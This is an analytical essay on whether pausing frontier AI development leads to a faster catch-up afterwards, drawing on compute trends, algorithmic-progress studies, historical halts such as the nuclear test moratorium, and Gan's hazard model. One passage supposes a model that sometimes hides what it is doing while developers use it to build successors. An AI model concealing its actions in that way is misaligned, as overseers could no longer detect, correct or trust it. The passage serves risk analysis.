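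After a three-year pause, the first big training run could have about 700 times the effective compute of one before the pause. This assumes that budgets double every year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch measured, or 3.3-fold over the pause. People who worried about an overhang described a scenario in which the increase could be 32,000-fold, which is far too high. In their scenario, Nvidia releases three generations of chips during the pause, each four times better than the last, so a dollar buys 64 times as much compute. Algorithms improve as fast as chips, and budgets again double every year.

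The effect of a pause on chip production would depend on why chips were scarce, which was disputed. If manufacturers held back because they doubted that demand would last, a pause would confirm their doubts and they would expand less. If they were already building as fast as physically possible, other customers were waiting to buy whatever AI developers gave up, and production would hardly change.

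I find it hard to read the shortage as clear evidence for either side.<br>

A queue of unfilled chip orders makes it more likely that chips keep accumulating during a short pause. But a developer that wanted many more chips when the pause ended would have to join the queue, so its first large training run would depend mostly on chips it already had and could divert from serving customers.

### Do better methods need large experiments?

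Researchers could keep looking for better methods during a pause, but they might not be able to test them at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence that scale matters. They took a small Transformer, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most individual improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so some improvements overlap.

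They also trained both designs at a range of sizes to measure how the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically. For very small training runs, the total might be only 20-fold.

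The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It is also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled, and the study stops in 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning at scale to improve models' reasoning. Still, Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Some methods look unimpressive in small runs, so researchers who cannot do large runs might never notice how good they are.

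*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The same was true if each project had been limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these needed many chips for a short test.

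Barnett's method leaves out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, so a cap on computation that would have done little to slow algorithmic progress in 2020 might slow it much more in 2028.

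The Transformer is consistent with both studies. Its inventors trained it on a single machine with eight chips, but most of its benefit came later, in far larger training runs. A similar discovery under a cap on training would mostly add to the overhang.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simple models of capability $C$, where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is training compute:

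$$C = A \times T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \min(A,T) \times T$$

In the left model, better algorithms always raise capability, even when compute is fixed. In the right model, which is deliberately extreme, they help only until $A$ reaches $T$. Capability then stays at $T^2$ until compute grows. Suppose a cap ends and a developer can suddenly use 11 times as much compute, as in the earlier two-year example. In the left model, capability rises 11-fold, because the developer has been using its better algorithms all along. In the right model, it could rise as much as 121-fold if algorithms improved enough during the pause.

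This happens only if researchers look for methods that they can't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that current methods may favour large runs because developers kept making their runs larger. Under a long-lasting limit, researchers might concentrate on getting more out of small runs, as many university laboratories do now. Capability would then rise during the pause, leaving a smaller jump when it ends. If the limit were about to expire, however, researchers would have good reason to prepare for bigger runs.

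*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established to what extent compute limits frontier research. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure whether extra researchers can compensate for having less compute for experiments was inconclusive. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor 11 times, but some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem and others as a possible physical barrier.

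A pause today would also leave researchers with AI agents that can do some of the work. A test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives some evidence of how far these agents could get with small experiments. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements quickly but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers' returns fell off much more slowly. This was one narrow task, so agents might still help a great deal with others.

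### The test case of Chinese developers

Some people argue that a shortage of compute makes researchers more inventive. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, so Chinese developers are a rough test of this claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the controls pushed these developers towards efficient methods. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. However, that study covers chipmakers, not AI developers, and patents are an imperfect measure of AI progress.

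The best-known case is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models attracted attention for performing well on limited compute. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the company used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. DeepSeek therefore had a legal supply of modern chips. Other Chinese firms stockpiled chips before restrictions took effect or rented cloud computing power, so it is hard to know how scarce compute was for any one developer.

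Chinese researchers could also borrow ideas from people with more compute. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and the other twelve came from elsewhere. That may understate the borrowing, since companies tend to cite their own work. During a worldwide pause, nobody would be running larger experiments for others to learn from. It is also unclear how many of its efficient methods DeepSeek would have found with unlimited chips, since efficiency would still have saved it money.

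The export controls are good evidence that capable researchers keep finding improvements when chips are harder to get, but weak evidence that scarcity makes them find improvements faster. A cap on training might encourage efficiency more strongly than the controls did, because developers could no longer improve their models by paying for larger training runs.

### Would people and money leave?

A pause might also shrink the field. Investors could put their money elsewhere, experienced researchers could take other jobs, and students could choose other subjects. When the pause ended, companies would have to rebuild their teams before they could use all their chips. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a ban that stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving. The field could shrink in that scenario because five years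 is long enough for people to build different careers.

The usual reply is that AI companies already have valuable products and would still need engineers to run them, make them cheaper and adapt them to new customers. Much of that expertise would be useful when training resumed. I think this reply is convincing for a pause of a year or two, but less convincing for a long one, because a company that isn't allowed to build a better model has less reason to pay for research aimed at building one, however much it earns from its current model.

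Progress during a pause depends at least as much on the pause's legal form as on its length. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers an agreement that makes some kinds of AI research a crime. It guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, partly because of the stigma, but calls the figure speculative. A rule that only limited the size of training runs would give researchers no comparable reason to leave the field.

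### Which pauses leave a large overhang

The largest overhang would probably follow a halt of one or two years with a known end date and no limits on small-scale research or chip purchases. Many of the chips would already be on order, companies would have a reason to keep building, and researchers could develop methods to use in the first large training run afterward. Such a halt comes closest to the earlier estimate of a 98-fold gain in two years.

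A cap on the size of training runs would leave a smaller overhang, made up of chips and any methods that work well only in large runs. Such a cap may be the easiest kind of pause to agree on, which makes the overhang argument more relevant than if a ban on all AI research were the only proposal.

A limit on the share of compute that companies use for capability research would have a milder effect. If a company normally used 60 per cent of its compute for this research and the limit was 20 per cent, it could triple its research compute when the limit ended. With Gan's elasticity of one half, research would become about 1.7 times as fast.

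A ban on both research and training that lasted many years would leave few unused methods and fewer people able to apply them. It could still leave plenty of chips if customer demand kept growing. To keep the overhang small, the rules would also have to limit new data centres or chip factories. Developers could not quickly make up for a factory that was never built.

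## Have other technologies jumped ahead after a halt?

Nobody has yet paused frontier AI for long enough to see what happens afterwards, but other technologies have stopped and started again. In a December 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched systematically for cases of catch-up growth among them and summarized the result as "No". The details are less clear-cut, and two military cases from outside the study look more like an overhang than most of the cases in it.

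### What Heninger looked for

Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database, which the Santa Fe Institute keeps, has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden jumps in technology supplied 21 case studies, most of which follow record performances over time.

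He looked for graphs showing steady growth, then a flat stretch, then growth fast enough to bring the technology back to its old trend line. He checked the history of each one he found, because it counted only if something outside the technology had caused the halt and better inputs had driven the recovery. An input here is whatever the technology depends on most, as AI depends on chips and cars depend on engines. He also tried starting with the halt, by thinking of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

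The halt had to be imposed from outside. Progress can also stop because engineers run out of ideas and resume when somebody has a new one, but such cases are poor evidence about the effects of a law that stops people from doing what they already know how to do.

This test is demanding because the pattern requires a full return to the old trend. The laboratory in Gan's model never quite returns to its old trend, so Heninger might have missed a real technology that behaved the same way.

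### Fast cars and jet engines

The closest match was the land speed record, the highest speed that any vehicle has averaged over a kilometre or a mile. Progress stopped in 1939. Nobody set a new record until 1947, or improved on that one by much until 1963. Records then rose extremely fast for two years but stalled again before quite reaching the line that Heninger fitted to the years from 1920 to 1940.

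During the Second World War, industry put racing cars aside for more urgent work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the land speed record for the first time.

Heninger treats this as a partial example. The most expensive record cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, which is very little to spend on a technology. He suspects somebody would have built a jet car sooner if more had depended on it, and the records would then have risen more smoothly. One reader of the study still thought "No" was the wrong summary, and would have preferred a count of the cases examined, with a note that one barely matched.

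Another problem with the analogy is that the war lasted for only the first six of the 24 slow years. For most of the remaining time, people were free to race but could not get the best engine, so they were more like an AI company that cannot buy the best chips than one that is forbidden to use them. The case shows that progress can jump when a much better input suddenly becomes available, but it is weaker evidence that progress jumps when a government lifts a ban.

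### Pauses with internal causes

The graph that looked most like Heninger's pattern shows the capacity of fibre-optic cables, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance. It has a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But the pause happened because engineers ran into a hard problem. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, while the fourth needed three that had to work together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement than the others.

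Particle accelerators have a similar history. The record collision energy rose in three waves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970, and 1970 to 2010. Each wave slowed as physicists got less and less out of existing designs, and a new design started the next one.

Heninger sets both cases aside because no outside force was involved, which is reasonable for a study of pauses. They are more relevant to the older idea of an overhang, in which everything is in place except an insight. Fibre optics did return to its trend once engineers had what they were missing, but Heninger attributes the recovery to better design, not to a stock of unused materials. The case therefore only half matches the older idea.

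### Prohibition and nuclear power

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved a great deal in those years, and other countries kept producing alcohol at scale, so American producers might have been able to make it much more cheaply when they returned. Heninger could not find cost data to check this, partly because the government changed how it reported economic statistics. He used consumption instead, which was lower after Prohibition than before it and so gives no sign of a sudden fall in costs. This is a weak test, though, because 1933 was one of the worst years of the Great Depression, and people had less money to spend on alcohol.

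Nuclear power stations became cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules made costs rise sharply. Supporters of nuclear power say sensible rules could cut today's costs by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level. Heninger points out that they do not expect costs to return to the old *trend*, which would make a new reactor about a million times cheaper. He fitted that trend to only four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and concedes it probably would not have continued for long.

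Nuclear power provides only predictions about what happens after a halt, because the rules restricting it are still in force. One reader thought it was an example of an overhang, since engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The reader predicted that growth after a reform would be slow while the industry trained workers and rebuilt its supply chains, then faster. The cost of materials would still keep reactors from becoming anything like a million times cheaper.

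### How much the search can establish

Heninger concludes that an overhang is possible and worth worrying about, but shouldn't be the default assumption. He thinks AI progress would more likely resume at its earlier pace or a slower one, if governments lifted the ban at all, partly because they rarely lift bans in full. He also expects a ban to drive away people and money and to weaken demand for inputs. Weaker demand wasn't a concern with racing cars because they account for almost none of the market for jet engines.

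Few of the several hundred graphs are relevant to the question, which concerns technologies that an outside force stopped and then released. Heninger discusses two such cases with any data, land speed and alcohol. Land speed had a burst of progress, but nobody knows what happened to costs for alcohol. Many of the remaining graphs had no clear trend to return to. Others showed pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which counts somewhat against the overhang argument, but a pause with an internal cause would often look like that too.

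A commenter at AI Impacts raises another objection, that most technologies may not develop an overhang because their progress depends on research on them, which a halt stops. Progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause on frontier AI. This difference is real, but on the earlier estimates cheaper compute alone leaves only a modest overhang. A large one requires companies to keep installing chips throughout the pause.

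Another reader proposed studying inputs whose prices fell quickly after their main patents expired, to see whether the products that depend on them suddenly improved or became more common. This would separate the effect of a cheaper input from the politics of a ban.

### Warships between the wars

Heninger asked readers for cases he had missed, and one suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. After the Washington Naval Conference, the great powers largely stopped building battleships, and the few they built had to stay within limits on size and armament. The treaty ended in 1936. Engineers had meanwhile kept improving aircraft, with stronger engines, better aerodynamics and new ways to attack ships. By the reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more during it. American naval tonnage rose almost sixfold between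 1940 and 1945.

Heninger found a series on naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. It seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him not to trust the numbers. The series mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places it seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also doubted that tonnage measured technology at all, since it depends mostly on the share of its income a country chooses to spend on its navy.

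The war explains the American build-up better than the treaties do. The naval writer argued that the United States would not have had thirty-odd large carriers in 1945 if there had been neither treaties nor a war. The treaties may instead have affected the kind of fleet the country built. They had restricted battleships while aircraft improved, and by the time the country was building as fast as it could, carriers had become useful enough to take priority. A cap on the size of AI training runs could have a similar effect, because developers would still be free to improve everything the cap does not cover.

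### The nuclear test moratorium

Nuclear testing offers better data, and Heninger did not consider it. In August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, while the two sides negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union carried out its last tests before the halt in early November. The American commitment expired at the end of 1959, but neither country resumed testing. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged in January 1960 not to test unless the West did, and the halt lasted 34 months. He announced its end on 31 August 1961, and the Soviet Union tested the next day.

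The test counts below are from the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit. The yields, which measure explosive power, are approximate.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Total Soviet yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 16 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 88 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 141 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
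| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 0.2 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any year before the halt. The Soviet Union carried out 138 tests from 1959 to 1962, an average of 34.5 a year, which is almost exactly its 1958 rate, so it made up all the tests it would have done at a constant rate. The United States averaged 26.5 a year over the same period, well below its 77 in 1958 and somewhat below its 32 in 1957. Neither country came close to the total it would have reached if testing had kept growing as it did before the halt. But the number of tests more than doubled in both countries in 1958, probably in part because they were hurrying to finish before a ban, so that year is a misleading guide to the trend.

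The Soviet Union far more than made up for the explosive yield it missed during the halt. Its tests in 1961 and 1962 released about 229 megatons, compared with 16 in 1958. Its largest bomb before the halt yielded 2.9 megatons, and in October 1961 it exploded a 50-megaton bomb. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a report by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, ranks 1962 and 1961 as the two most active years of atmospheric testing by total yield, followed by 1958 and 1954. American tests after the halt released less energy. The main Pacific series of 1962 released about 38 megatons in 31 tests, and most of the tests in Nevada were small and underground.

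### Stored designs or politics?

American laboratories kept designing nuclear weapons during the halt in testing, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). William Ogle had led the test division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and he interviewed more than 70 people involved in the events. In May 1959, officials and laboratory staff discussed warheads they wanted to test for the Minuteman, Atlas and Titan missiles. The Livermore laboratory also introduced the idea of a weapon that would kill mainly by radiation, later known as the neutron bomb. When the United States resumed testing in the Pacific in 1962, 20 of the 31 tests there were of new designs.

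The main evidence of Soviet preparation is the pace of testing after the halt ended. In the foreword to Ogle's book, John Foster reports 45 tests in 65 days from 1 September 1961, by the American count at the time, 14 of them above a megaton. Nobody could improvise a programme like that in a few weeks, and Foster saw every sign of careful preparation. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had prepared to test while they were still negotiating.

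The United States had meanwhile dismantled much of its ability to test nuclear weapons. The army had 1,000 people at the Eniwetok proving ground in the Pacific at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later. In August 1959 the government disbanded the scientific group that had run overseas tests for more than ten years, which Ogle considers possibly the most damaging decision of the moratorium. Officials expected public fear of fallout to rule out atmospheric tests even if the negotiations failed. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, put the chance that the United States would ever resume testing at about 50 per cent, and he did not want to spend much on elaborate instruments for underground tests until he knew the tests would take place.

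The United States managed an underground test within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but took until April 1962 to start its Pacific series. Foster calls the return technically agonising and very costly. Ogle is less sure how much the lost facilities mattered, and writes that keeping Eniwetok open might not have let the tests start sooner or taught the laboratories more. This is a notable concession, because the government commissioned his book for people who might have to restart atmospheric testing, and its editors plainly wanted the country to stay ready.

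Politics determined when the halt ended and much of what followed. The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes its end to pressure for testing on both sides. Kennedy resumed testing because Khrushchev had, and the US government quickly organised the Pacific series in response. The 50-megaton bomb also looks more like a demonstration than a weapon the Soviet Union needed, since it built only one operational bomb of that kind. Some of the 1962 tests may have been another rush to finish before a ban, as negotiations were continuing.

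The political decision and the preparation done during the halt probably both mattered. There would have been no burst of tests without the decision, but a government that had designed and prepared nothing for three years could not have set off 45 bombs in 65 days. We can't tell from the yearly test counts how much each contributed, because testing would have fallen again after 1962 whether the countries had used up their stored designs or tensions had eased.

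The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. As with the naval treaties, much of the work moved to what the rules still allowed. Underground tests became routine, and the National Security Archive judges that this helped both superpowers keep developing weapons.

### What carries over to AI

These cases cannot show how often a halt leads to a burst. Land speed records, American warships and nuclear tests all surged after a halt, but readers suggest naval treaties and historians remember the tests of 1961 because something dramatic happened. Heninger's search has the opposite bias, since it could easily miss a partial recovery. The record supports his view that a full return to trend is rare, but it gives much less reason to think that AI would simply resume at its old pace.

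In all three surges, work on something essential had continued during the halt for independent reasons. Air forces wanted jet engines and better aircraft whether or not anyone was racing cars or building battleships, and governments kept paying weapons designers while testing was halted. AI is in a similar position to the extent that customers keep paying for chips and companies keep their researchers. If a ban drove away both the customers and the researchers, AI would be more like the nuclear power industry.

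A nuclear test is also more like a training run than like a gain in capability. The sudden rise in the number of tests suggests that developers might start many large runs as soon as a pause ended, but it doesn't show how much better their models would be. Developers would probably also need longer than the Soviet testers did, because large runs take a long time. But AI increasingly helps to design its successors, which jet engines and bombs never did, so the later stages of catch-up could be faster than anything in these histories.

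The moratorium also complicates the earlier conclusion that a pause with a known end date would leave the largest overhang. It had no agreed end date after 1959, and the uncertainty discouraged American investment in testing. But the Soviet government chose when to end the moratorium, so it could prepare for a date that the United States could only guess. If an AI pause worked the same way, the overhang would be largest for whichever country or company was planning to break it.

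## Is a pause followed by fast catch-up riskier than no pause?

Some technologies advanced quickly after a halt, and AI probably would too if companies kept their chips and researchers. But a pause followed by fast catch-up may still be safer than no pause.

### Three claims about the overhang

Critics of a pause make three claims and often run them together. The mildest is that a pause causes faster progress later. A stronger one is that the faster progress makes a pause less useful than it looks. The boldest is that a pause is worse than no pause at all. The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which its author wrote in 2023 and published later, complains that critics are often unclear about which kind of argument they are making. (The author also lists two arguments about effort, namely that campaigning for a pause would bring bad publicity or take people away from better projects.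 Either could be right whatever happens to the supply of chips.)

A pause that causes faster progress later is almost certainly less useful than it looks. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause still delays the end of the takeoff period, but by 5.2 months rather than a full year.

According to the essay, a pause is worse than no pause only if two further things are true. First, most progress in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, has to come from studying models that are close to superhuman. Second, the rebound has to be so fast that researchers know less about alignment when AI reaches a given level than they would have known at that level without a pause. The essay starts with a presumption that a pause is not worse, because delay is its direct effect and the rebound is a side effect. I would give that presumption only a little weight, because the value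 of a delay depends on how people use it.

### The case that speed harms

Suppose AI capability rises from 0 to 10 over ten years. On a steady path, it gains one point a year. On a path with a pause, it stays at 0 for nine years and gains all ten points in the last. Both paths reach 10 at the same time, but researchers have a year with each generation of models on the steady path and about five weeks on the other.

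Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that time is more valuable for safety late in AI development, when researchers have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what a dangerous one looks like. Smoother progress also gives governments, standard-setters and auditors more time to prepare. Stein-Perlman adds that society seems to learn mostly from systems in wide use, whereas safety researchers could get much of what they need if developers shared unreleased models with them. A rule that delayed releases but not training would therefore set back society's preparation more than it set back safety research.

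Developers moving fast could also miss a warning. Suppose a model at level 6 sometimes hides what it is doing, and investigators need three months to notice and confirm this. By then, developers on the steady path are still at level 6, but those on the fast path are past level 8 and may have used the faulty model to help build its successors.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that this case has hidden assumptions. It assumes that danger begins at 10. If danger begins at 2, the steady path gets there after two years and the paused path after more than nine. The case also assumes that lessons from weaker models still hold for dangerous ones, which researchers strongly disagree about, and that developers make up every point they missed.

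### A later arrival and a smaller jump

Developers probably would not recover all the progress lost during a pause, and in Gan's model every later milestone still arrives later than it would have without one. A pause also helps most if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it, so someone who thinks that unlikely within three years would have less reason to expect a three-year pause to help.

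Stein-Perlman compares two extremes. In one, developers jump back to an underlying curve of progress as soon as a pause ends. In the other, they resume at their old pace and stay behind by the length of the pause. He expects the truth to lie somewhere in between and says he doesn't know where, but he gives reasons to doubt a full recovery.

Developers learn from each training run. A run of $10^{28}$ operations would go better if the same company had done one of $10^{27}$ a year earlier, and a company coming out of a pause would lack that experience. AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models speed up research, earn revenue, attract investors and staff, and produce data about how people use them. A pause would interrupt all of this. A frightening new capability could instead slow progress by leading governments or companies to hold back, but Stein-Perlman judges that,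 on balance, AI progress speeds up later progress.

These reasons are weaker for a cap on the largest training runs, because companies would keep selling AI and improving it below the cap. A commenter on the 2023 essay guesses that such a cap would still produce about 90 per cent of the overhang problem, but that estimate may be too high.

People who think the last stretch before superhuman AI is the most important often expect it to last a couple of years at most. The essay's author replies that a fast catch-up would take much of that stretch from safety researchers only if developers used up the overhang within months, and doubts that they could.

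Gan's scenario allows a rough check. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the laboratory's time in the upper half of the capability scale from 2.9 months to 2.1, as calculated earlier, but raises its time in the lower half from 15.1 months to 21.1. Safety researchers gain six months with weaker models and lose a little over three weeks with stronger ones. The trade is bad only if a month with the stronger models is more useful than about seven months with the weaker ones. That is a much stronger claim than that stronger models are more useful, though some people might accept it, particularly if they share the view of Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing, that safety research suffers when researchers have no new models to study.

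### Adding up the danger

A pause allows time for research, but the current AI model can still do harm during it. Gan therefore separates the state hazard of the current model from the step hazard of each advance. The catastrophe he considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Assume for the moment that safety research achieves nothing. This is the hardest case for a pause, since the extra time then buys no protection. The hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet, is

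$$\lambda = h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}$$

Capability $F$ runs from 0 to 1 as before, $h(F)$ is the state hazard, and $k(F)$ is the step hazard per unit of capability. The cumulative hazard $H$ is the total hazard over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to $H = 1.386$.

One can add up the same hazard by capability level instead of by month:

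$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,t'(F)\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

The factor $t'(F)$, the number of months the laboratory spends per unit of capability, multiplies only the state hazard. Total step hazard is the same whether the laboratory moves through the capability scale in a year or a month, because doubling the speed doubles the hazard per month and halves the number of months.

Suppose the laboratory pauses for $\delta$ months when its capability is $F_*$. It makes no advances during this time, so the pause adds only the current model's state hazard, $\delta\,h(F_*)$.

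After the pause, it passes through each level faster, because it has more compute than it would have had there without one. Let $R(F)$ be its research capacity on reaching level $F$ at full speed, and $B$ the capacity that it gave up by pausing. By the earlier formula for arrival dates, its capacity at that level is now $R(F) + B$. The next small step takes the same amount of research as before, so the time it needs shrinks in proportion:

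$$\frac{\text{time at level } F \text{ with the pause}}{\text{time at level } F \text{ at full speed}} = \frac{R(F)}{R(F) + B}$$

The laboratory therefore saves a fraction $B/(R(F)+B)$ of its usual time at each level. Multiplying the time saved by the state hazard there, and adding up, gives the total saving. If $t_0'(F)$ is the number of months per unit of capability at full speed, Gan's result for the change in cumulative hazard is

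$$\Delta H = \delta\,h(F_*) - \int_{F_*}^{1} \frac{B}{R(F) + B}\,h(F)\,t_0'(F)\,dF$$

A pause lowers the risk if the state hazard it saves later exceeds the state hazard it adds while the laboratory waits.

### Why a useless year can still lower the risk

For a 12-month pause at the start, Gan finds that waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 per cent. This is strange because nobody in the scenario learns anything about safety during the year.

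The explanation is that the laboratory waits while the risk is low and then moves quickly through the period when it is high. Its first model carries a state hazard of 0.00235 a month and its last one 0.598, about 250 times as much. A year with the first model is less dangerous than a day and a half with the last. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory then gets through the dangerous levels faster.

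The benefit therefore comes from the overhang. If compute stood still during the pause, no catch-up would follow to offset the 0.028, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Gan also considers a steady slowdown, which cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of the laboratory's compute throughout the takeoff, so that the takeoff ends at month 30 instead of month 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the probability more, by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the worst ones.

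The effect of a year-long pause on risk depends on when it starts. By month 12.8, the current model is nearly ten times as dangerous per month as the first one, and a year of waiting adds as much hazard as the fast catch-up removes. A pause that starts later raises the risk, and one that starts at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

The result also depends on how the danger is spread over the scale. Gan assumes that three quarters of it comes in the upper half, and that the total is split equally between state and step hazard. If every model were equally dangerous to have around, the pause would add risk, because the takeoff period would end 5.2 months later and nothing would offset the extra time. If all the danger came from advances, the pause would make no difference. With a takeoff period of 36 months, the benefit of an early pause shrinks to 2.3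 percentage points. A lower starting risk also shrinks the benefit but doesn't reverse it. From 10 per cent, the same pause would bring the probability down to roughly 8.8 per cent.

Other dangers continue during a pause, but they add little to the total risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates of about 1 in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. Together, these come to about a thousandth of a percentage point per year. Gan stops counting risk when AI surpasses top human experts, which is a bigger omission. If the danger continues after that point, what people have learned by then matters more than how quickly they reached it.

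A pause might also change which systems developers build, and the accounting assumes that it doesn't. One commenter on the 2023 essay worries that a ban on larger language models would push researchers towards other designs whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. The commenter also sees a possible benefit, that developers might instead build more useful systems around existing language models, whose reasoning is fairly easy to monitor. Either change would alter Gan's $h$ and $k$, and could easily matter more than a few months of catch-up.

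### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan's result needs step hazard to be exactly proportional to speed, and he says that faster catch-up could add risk if it were not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study this assumption for technology as a whole. They let the danger per month from new technology vary with speed raised to a power $\zeta$. Leaving out policy, the total danger from moving through a range of technology levels $A$ is

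$$\int \bar\delta\, A^{\alpha}\, \dot A^{\,\zeta - 1}\, dA$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress, $\bar\delta$ sets the overall scale of the danger and $\alpha$ describes how it varies with the level of technology. The important part is the exponent $\zeta - 1$. At $\zeta = 1$ it is zero, so speed drops out, as in Gan's model. At $\zeta = 2$, covering the same ground twice as fast doubles the total danger. Below 1, faster progress is safer.

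The table shows how much the results of Gan's scenario depend on this exponent. It uses his 12-month pause at the start and keeps the danger at full speed unchanged. The figures for $\zeta = 1$ are his, and the others are calculated from his formulas.

| Exponent $\zeta$ | Change in step hazard | Change in cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.17 | 70% |
| 1.5 | +0.13 | −0.04 | 74% |
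| 2 | +0.29 | +0.11 | 78% |
| 3 | +0.70 | +0.53 | 85% |

The pause stops helping at an exponent of about 1.6. Gan's catch-up is gentle, though, never exceeding twice the normal pace for a given level. A company that instead jumped several levels at once with one enormous training run would skip the state hazard of the levels in between, but even an exponent slightly above 1 could make the jump very dangerous.

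There are reasons to expect an exponent above 1. Testers who have to examine two new models in the time they used to spend on one will probably find fewer faults in each, and a second accident may happen before governments have dealt with the first. For many dangers, though, each experiment may carry the same risk however soon it follows the last, as in Russian roulette. The exponent is then exactly 1. Some precautions also cover several dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

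They find that shared precautions can make faster progress safer even at exponents above 1, if a government already gives up the ideal amount of consumption for safety. They call this a limited lesson, not a thorough study. This result seems a poor guide to an 18-month takeoff, because a government would have little time to find the ideal amount.

As long as existing technology carries any risk, stopping growth forever makes a catastrophe certain eventually. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage from the paper reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), they add that the safest rate may be finite, though still above zero, if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it has little relevance to a one-year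 pause in one technology.

The 2024 draft also gives an example in which slower growth is clearly better. Suppose protective measures improve over time, regardless of how the dangerous technology develops, so that the hazard rate is $A_t/(1+t)^2$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^k$ with $k$ below 1, the total danger stays finite and civilisation may survive. If $k$ is above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. New laws and repairs to vulnerable computer systems may work this way, and a pause would give them time to take effect even if safety researchers discovered nothing.

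### What evidence could decide the point

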